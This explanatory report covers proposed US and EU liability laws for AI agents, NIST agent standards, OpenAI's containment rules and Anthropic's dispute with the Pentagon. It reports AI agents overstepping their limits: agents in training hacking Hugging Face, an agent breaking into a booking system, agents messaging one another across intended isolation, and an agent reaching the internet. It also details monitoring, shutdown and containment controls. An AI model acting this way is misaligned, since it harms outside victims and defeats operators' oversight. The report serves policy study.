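The comparison could even hurt OpenAI. If every major developer had recognised before July that agents might escape and attack outsiders, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Pusateri did not say when the other companies had identified the problem, and a court would need to know. If they recognised the risk only because of the attack on Hugging Face, that would not show that OpenAI should have anticipated it.

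## Proposed laws on who pays for harm done by AI agents

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face rely mostly on laws written with human wrongdoers in mind. In autumn 2026, members of Congress proposed new laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want the developers and operators of AI agents to be liable when the agents hack computers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted a bill to help outsiders sue developers. The European Union is extending its rules on defective products to software. Incidents and older political aims explain these measures better than company promises do, although the promises could become important evidence in court.

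Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took the place of someone who had already signed up. The user had not asked the agent to hack anything, and the developer had not chosen the target. A law like California's AB 316 would stop both of them from arguing in their defense that the agent acted on its own, but a court would still have to decide whether either was at fault.

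### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes different rules for operators and developers:

- An operator, meaning the person or company running an agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
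- A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The user and the developer could both face criminal charges as well as civil claims. Under these rules, the man who wanted a place in the fitness class would probably not be liable, because he had no reason to expect a hack. The developer might be liable. Its best defence would be that its safeguards were reasonable, or that nobody could have known what the agent was able to do.

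Reports disagree about how much fault the bill requires. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) described Hawley as seeking strict liability for developers, which would require no fault. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The developer rule that 葉 describes is closest to negligence, since "reasonable" and "should have known" are standard negligence terms. 葉's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and came later, while Krishnan and Roll Call were covering a hearing held the day before the announcement.

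Murphy said that executives could go to prison under the bill if their products did damage. Legislators seldom make carelessness a serious crime, and a court might hesitate to jail an executive over something she should have known but didn't. But a law that required proof of intent might never apply to a developer whose agent chose its own target.

According to 葉, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. It is less certain that private victims could. The existing Act lets people sue hackers in some circumstances, for example if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, but it forbids suits over the negligent design of software. Unless the bill changes that exception, a company like Hugging Face might struggle to use the Act against a careless developer.

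Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but other coverage described only plans to introduce it. Either way, the bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, though the sponsors could then reintroduce it.

### The Senate hearing

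Hawley had already begun investigating the attack, the Washington Examiner reported in *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. On 30 September he chaired a subcommittee hearing on "rogue" agents. He argued that an agent is a product, and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay if the agent shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to attend. The company said the invitation had arrived only five days before the hearing.

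Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already support civil cases. He thought criminal law was harder to use, because hacking offences can require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm also proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent carries out a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. The strict liability rule would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

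Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described a different kind of case, in which a model guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. Existing law clearly covers the attacker, who meant to break in. But the attacker may be abroad or have no money, so the developer may be the victim's only realistic source of compensation.

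Two other witnesses wanted more information about what developers do. Chris Painter, the president of METR, called for more public disclosure of models' capabilities and of incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research wanted Congress to require companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to preserve agents' written reasoning. Such records would also help plaintiffs in lawsuits, who have to prove what a developer knew and did.

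Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans were less keen on new rules. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments alone.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act a week later, on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue the developers. A third party is a person or company other than the developer or its customer, such as Hugging Face or the person bumped from the fitness class.

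Under existing law, a developer's terms of service cannot limit claims by third parties, who have not signed them. But American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the losses are purely financial. A developer can also argue that it owed the third party no duty of care, or that the user's instructions were the real cause of the harm. A statute could remove any of these obstacles.

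How much the CLAIM Act would help plaintiffs depends on what they would have to prove and which defences developers would keep. If plaintiffs had to prove recklessness, few could use the new right. If a court could presume fault once an agent had hacked someone, the developer, which has most of the relevant records, would have to justify its safeguards. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the text as draft legislation, so Trahan can still change its terms before she introduces it.

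### Two European directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software such as AI, without proof of negligence. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

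The directive gives companies several defences. The most important for AI applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer of a new kind of agent might often try to use this defence, although member states may restrict it. Companies cannot use contracts to avoid liability, and free open-source software is exempt if its developer does not supply it commercially.

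The directive would not have helped Hugging Face after the break-in, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI had not placed its experimental models on the market. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of personal data files. The person bumped from the fitness class could not have claimed either, because losing a place in a class is none of these.

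The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have still required claimants to prove fault but made that easier. Courts could have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care led to the harm, and could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Businesses as well as individuals could have made claims under it, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have had a better chance of compensation than under the Product Liability Directive.

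The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Technology trade associations had argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who had led the European Parliament's work on it, said the withdrawal would benefit only big technology companies.

Industry got the result it wanted, but its influence is hard to separate from other causes. National governments had made little progress on the text in more than two years, some members of the Parliament also thought it premature, and the Commission was cutting regulation in many areas to help European businesses compete. Industry was less successful with the Product Liability Directive, which covers stand-alone software despite objections from technology associations.

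### What a developer would do under each rule

The choice between strict liability, negligence and recklessness affects both who bears a loss and how careful developers are. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of causing $1.5 billion of harm, and better isolation costing $3 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is 0.5% of $1.5 billion, or $7.5 million, so the precaution is worth taking because it costs $4.5 million less.

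| Rule | What the developer pays if it skips the precaution and the harm happens | Expected cost of skipping it | Cost of taking it | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Negligence | $1.5 billion, because skipping it was unreasonable | $7.5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Recklessness only | Nothing, if it was careless but not reckless | Nothing | $3 million | No |

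Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have applied roughly the last of these rules to a loss this large if the developer had published a safety protocol and followed it. Such a rule leaves victims without compensation and can also discourage a company from looking for danger. If the developer's own staff had calculated the 0.5% risk and warned their managers, victims might be able to prove that it knowingly took a serious risk. A developer that never did the calculation would be safer in court. The phrase "should have known" in the Hawley-Murphy bill would remove much of that advantage.

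Strict liability and negligence give the same result in the table only on the assumption that victims can prove their case. Under a negligence rule, they have to identify the missing precaution and show that it was reasonable. If the developer thinks they would succeed only 30% of the time, its expected cost of skipping the precaution falls to $2.25 million, which is less than the precaution costs. In this example, the negligence rule gives the developer a financial reason to take the precaution only if victims would win more than 40% of the time. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Fault may be harder to infer from an unexpected hack by an agent, since experts still disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

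The two rules also differ in who bears the harm when a precaution is too expensive. If isolating the agent cost $10 million, the developer would skip it under either rule, and skipping it would not be negligent. The developer would still pay for the harm under strict liability, but the victims would bear it under negligence.

No liability rule works well if the developer cannot pay for the harm. A start-up with $300 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost from skipping the precaution is at most $1.5 million. Taking the precaution costs twice as much, so the start-up would skip it even under strict liability. Legislators could address this by requiring insurance, since an insurer covering the full $1.5 billion would have reason to insist on the precaution.

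### Whether strict liability would slow useful products

Opponents of stricter liability argue that it would keep good products off the market. Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, as quoted by NBC News, said in 2025 that "outdated liability rules discourage innovation" by exposing developers to unlimited legal risk. Her bill would have protected developers whose tools professionals use in fields such as medicine and law, unless the developers acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that an earlier liability bill from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy, even though part of that bill required only reasonable care.

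The argument is sound in some cases. Suppose no affordable precaution is available for the agent in the example. The agent would earn its developer $5 million and bring other people $20 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as faster medical research. After subtracting the $7.5 million of expected harm, society would gain $17.5 million on average. But the developer would expect to lose $2.5 million under strict liability, so it would not release the agent, whereas it would under negligence.

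One reply is that the developer could often raise its prices, and it would need to collect only $2.5 million of the $20 million to break even. Strict liability also blocks products that ought to be blocked. If the agent benefited other people by only $1 million, it would do more harm than good on average, but a developer would release it under a negligence rule because the victims would bear the harm.

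Another reply is to limit strict liability to the worst harms. LawAI recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It points out that under existing law, a criminal's deliberate misuse of a model may break the chain of causation and free the developer from liability, even if the criminal has no money to compensate anyone. Ohm's proposal is similarly limited to death and serious injury. Rules this narrow would not affect most AI products, so the argument about innovation is much weaker against them. They would also not cover most agent incidents so far.

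Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. He thought negligence law could still push companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Strict liability for agents would therefore probably require a new statute.

### What developers say about agent liability

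Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 for its planned sale of shares. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". It also said that a serious accident involving another company's AI could hurt its business.

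Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors that it could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents caused harm while acting for users, and that its contracts might not protect it. A contract can make a customer responsible for how it uses an agent, but it cannot stop someone outside the contract from suing. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, had reported in September that Anthropic regarded liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

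The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is evidence that the law is unsettled, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate this to investors. It is not evidence that Anthropic expects to lose such cases, because companies list risks partly to avoid being sued by investors over omissions. A plaintiff could also quote the warning as proof that harm was foreseeable, as California's Attorney General has done with OpenAI's warning.

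Hawley told the hearing that AI executives admit their products are out of control and then say, "But we're not responsible for it." Anthropic's public record does not fit this description well. It proposed shared liability for poor safety protocols in 2024 and also opposed the liability shield in an Illinois bill. OpenAI supported that bill and later disowned the shield. After the hearing, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company would work with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves open who should pay when safety measures fail.

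### Where the proposals came from

The Hawley-Murphy bill matches recent incidents more closely than it matches any safety framework. It deals only with hacking by agents, and it followed reports that agents had attacked companies and government websites. Frameworks typically cover several dangers, including biological weapons. Other lawmakers reacted to the same events. Sabin (2026) reported in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for agents in September. Trahan described the attack on Hugging Face as possibly the first in a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

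Hawley had wanted AI companies to face liability for years before the attack, so the attack does not explain why he chose that remedy. A framework that he and Senator Richard Blumenthal published in 2023, available from Blumenthal's office, already called for private lawsuits against AI companies. In 2025 he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, federal and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. The attack probably gave Hawley a reason to apply liability to a narrower subject.

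Plaintiffs' lawyers had a clearer interest in the AI LEAD Act. The supporters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* included the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that sues technology companies, and Linda Lipsen, who heads the national association of trial lawyers. The Hawley-Murphy bill relies more on prosecutors, who do not need private lawyers. The CLAIM Act would give plaintiffs' lawyers more cases, but that does not show they asked for it. One plaintiffs' lawyer, Ryan Clarkson, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law could already do much of what the bill would do.

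The Hawley-Murphy bill's requirement of reasonable safeguards is the closest match with a company's position. In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that developers should have a duty to take reasonable measures against misuse. The match is very weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, because reasonable care has been the ordinary test of negligence for generations, and Hawley had already used it in the AI LEAD Act. The bill's reference to recklessness also has an older source in federal law, which punishes hackers who recklessly cause damage. At the hearing, Hawley rejected letting AI companies write their own regulations.

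Trahan's work suggests another reason these bills owe so little to company promises. In June 2026 she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would turn state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Much of that draft therefore derives, through the state laws, from what developers were already doing. The CLAIM Act had no such practice to draw on, because safety frameworks explain how a company will test and protect its models but not how it will compensate people if those protections fail.

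Frameworks could still matter a great deal if Congress passed the Hawley-Murphy bill. A prosecutor would have to show that a developer knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Developers test for this ability and often publish the results. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity under its own framework, so it would struggle to convince a court that it didn't know what the model could do. Skipping such tests would give a developer little protection if its competitors ran them. The main dispute would then be whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, and the promises in its framework would be among the first things a court looked at.

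## Technical standards for AI agents that act on their own

A court deciding whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable will look for an accepted standard to compare them with. Officials and engineers are still writing one for AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose technical guidance is mostly voluntary, started a programme on agents in February 2026. Companies have meanwhile written their own protocols and safety rules, which could end up in official standards and, through them, in law.

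### What a standard has to settle

Suppose a dental clinic uses an AI agent to order supplies. The supplier needs a way to tell that it is dealing with an agent and whom the agent represents. The clinic needs to limit which accounts the agent can use and how much it can spend, and to decide which orders need the office manager's approval. It also needs a log of what the agent did, a way to stop the agent partway through a task, and a rule on who tells the supplier if the agent gets into another customer's account.

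These choices affect one another. If the agent logs in with the manager's password, the log can't show which of them placed an order. If the manager has to approve all 200 of the agent's actions in a day, she will probably start approving them without reading them. If she approves only orders above $500, the agent can split a $900 order in two and place both without approval. A standard that required only "human approval" would not resolve these problems.

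### NIST's work on agents

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its programme on AI agent standards on 17 February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, help for open protocols, and research on agents' identity and security. The goals in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* are as much commercial as protective. The agency wants people to adopt agents widely and with confidence, and agents to work smoothly across systems.

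NIST took comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April. It also invited people to sign up for listening sessions on particular sectors, so developers had a formal way to influence the work early. NIST has since published two blog posts on identity, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, but neither is a standard.

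The agency has gone further on what companies should do when an agent misbehaves. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The workshop was a response to a federal directive, President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Officials were already working on the subject before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

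The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) include a section on information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. They distinguish this kind of continuous exchange from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a government body.

### The ten practices of October 2026

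By autumn, federal agencies were using "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI", and NIST's centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the centre issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that they particularly concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's test in July involved both kinds of model.

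Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a company should give an agent only the access its task requires and state the task's limits clearly. The company should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and be able to shut the agents down quickly. After an incident, it should strengthen its containment before restarting, contact anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

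The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits or undermine human oversight. The incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company, and the agencies want companies to prepare for near misses too. This definition is much broader than the one in SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face fits the federal definition, since OpenAI had not told its agents to target that company.

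The definition leaves out actions that an attacker induced. Suppose the clinic's agent emails patients' records to a stranger. If the agent misunderstood its task, this is probably a control incident. If it obeyed instructions that someone had hidden on a web page, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and the clinic would have an ordinary security breach. The harm to patients is the same in both cases, and the clinic may need days to find out which one occurred.

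The practices draw heavily on older cybersecurity guidance, which the agencies cite throughout, but some seem to reflect what happened in July. The agencies want companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and OpenAI had learned of the attack from Hugging Face. They also want agents to communicate only through intended channels. In July, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate left messages for one another, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

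In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies want companies to coordinate with affected parties, but a voluntary practice gives victims no right to a warning or compensation. NIST lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

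### Protocols that companies wrote

A protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI models with outside tools and data. Connecting 10 AI applications to 20 tools could take 200 pieces of software without a shared protocol, but takes 30 with one, because each application and tool only has to support the protocol.

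An application using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) first requests a list of available actions from a tool's server. The model picks an action, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result. MCP partly addresses permissions by giving servers an optional way to check that an application has authority to use an account. Its specification recommends that a person be able to refuse an action, but the protocol can't enforce this. Each application's developers decide how to handle approvals, logs and stopping the agent.

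OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by their competitor Anthropic, in 2025. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Google had already given the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with one another. The fund's board controls the budget and admits projects, but MCP's existing maintainers kept control of its technical direction. Anthropic therefore gave up ownership but may not have lost much influence over the design.

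Official work builds on MCP only tentatively. In describing its initiative, NIST supports "community-led" protocols but does not name any company's protocol. However, the paper on identity and authorisation from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence listed MCP among the existing standards that the centre might use in a demonstration. If a NIST guideline adopted MCP, it would also adopt the companies' design choices, including optional authorisation, unless NIST added stricter terms. Anthropic would not have needed to lobby for this, because so many companies already use the protocol.

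### OpenAI's rules on containment and stopping

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would halt a process if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job kept running for about two and a half hours. If the August rule was in force and covered this alert, OpenAI should have stopped the job within about 45 minutes. Stan (2026) reported the delay in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, while members of Congress were calling for mandatory "kill switches".

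OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It set out its current rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The table compares them with the federal practices.

| Subject | Federal practices | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Limit it to an approved list where possible, through a monitored gateway | None while frontier models are training |
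| Stopping an agent | Be able to block, contain or terminate it rapidly | Model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision |
| Testing the controls | Use people and AI systems, but use AI only where it could not harm critical systems | OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out |
| Telling others | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public | Disclose failures where possible and appropriate; an internal safety group settles disagreements |

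OpenAI is stricter and more specific on containment, while the agencies are clearer about who should be told of a failure. The 35-second limit is less impressive than it sounds because, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it runs from the decision to intervene. In September more than two hours passed between the start of the human check and the shutdown, and a faster switch would have saved only the time staff spent carrying out their decision. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by ending a job automatically if its monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

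Once OpenAI's employees start using a model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on containment and more on monitoring, filters and alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends). For employees who use its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI normally requires an automatic reviewer that refers risky actions back to the user. This might help with the dental clinic's problem of too many approvals, if the reviewer picks out the right actions.

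### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it is meant to guide development from 2027. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

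A company could adopt both sets of rules, because Microsoft's draft covers a model's own conduct and OpenAI's rules mostly cover the systems around it. But the two sets conflict over how much to trust the model's conduct. OpenAI holds that nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Rules like Microsoft's protect people only if training makes the model obey them, and a model that ignored its limits in other ways might also ignore a rule about shutdown. Microsoft presumably has technical controls too, but a standard that copied only the draft would leave them out.

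The two approaches may also conflict over human approval. OpenAI accepts that agents in training take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually, and it uses containment to limit the damage. A standard based on Microsoft's ranking would have to specify whether the power to stop a training run counts as human control or whether a person must approve some of the steps.

OpenAI wants governments to make some of these precautions compulsory. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for laws requiring developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. These requests and the federal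 practices came within weeks of each other and followed the same incidents, so their similarities are poor evidence that OpenAI shaped the federal text.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A legislature can give legal force to a standard by citing it in a statute. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's voluntary risk management profile for generative AI or a similar framework.

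California's SB 53 gives standards a weaker role. It requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to SB 53 and to the EU's AI Act, cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. OpenAI says only that such standards inform its approach and does not promise to meet every requirement in them.

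A law can also presume that a company complies if it follows a standard. The AI Act does this for "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, although an authority can still prove a breach. Signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI does not create this presumption.

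Government contracts are another route, and the best example comes from cybersecurity. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 sets out ways to protect sensitive government information, and the US Defense Department requires many of its contractors to follow them. In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. It had scored itself 104 out of 110, but a consultant later gave it −142. An agency that buys AI agents could write the October practices into its contracts in the same way.

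Finally, a court can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a girl broke her leg on a school's monkey bars, and South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard evidence about playground safety guidelines, even though the guidelines were not binding on the school. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI can't easily use the October practices this way, because the agencies published them three months after the attack. They could cite the older guidance behind the practices, such as the advice to give software only the access it needs. As Hurwitz and Lu found, though, a standard rarely decides a case by itself.

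### Which rules bind agents today

No federal statute sets general rules for how American developers must identify, supervise or stop an agent, though standards on controlling advanced AI are due in January 2027. Under older laws, the people and companies behind agents can be liable for negligence or hacking. In California, AB 316 stops them from avoiding liability by blaming the agent's autonomy. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A dental clinic may therefore have to pay for 500 boxes of gloves that its agent ordered by mistake.

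SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises in their safety frameworks, including any about agents. OpenAI's framework mainly covers released models, plus some risks from models used internally, but the company's strictest containment rules apply to models still in training. SB 53 may not require OpenAI to follow those rules unless it adds them to the framework. California could still sue for deception if OpenAI misdescribed its practices.

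The EU's AI Act goes further. Besides its duties for models with systemic risk, it has since August 2026 required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act requires automatic logs and human overseers who can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Starting in December 2027, those requirements would apply to an agent that screens job applicants.

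## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon

A contract can limit how a government agency uses AI even where no law does. Anthropic's terms for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the Pentagon told the company to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

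### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic had relaxed many of its ordinary rules for them, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but both limits applied throughout. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

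That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do. For example, agencies can often buy records of people's movements or web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

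Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted the contradiction in treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

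Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The Pentagon wrote its risk assessment afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

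### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The older one, which Lin considered, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, a 2018 law, covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, so the Pentagon can apply it more broadly.

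Lin suspended the first label in March. In August, she ruled against the label, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and several agencies' orders to stop using Claude. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its models.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second label by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, finding that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation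 Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

Lin's findings weaken Katsas's examples. She says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude when it encountered refusals, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation when talking to a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection before the Pentagon applied the label. Katsas's broader point is sound, because a buyer can't inspect a model well enough to rule out an unwelcome refusal. But that applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude posed no greater technical risk than the others.

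The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had advocated limits for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin reasoned that the Pentagon had also accepted the limits themselves for two years, and punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's public statement. That statement was both a refusal and a criticism, so the timing fits either explanation. Michael's complaint about the press is stronger evidence, and it supports Lin's explanation.

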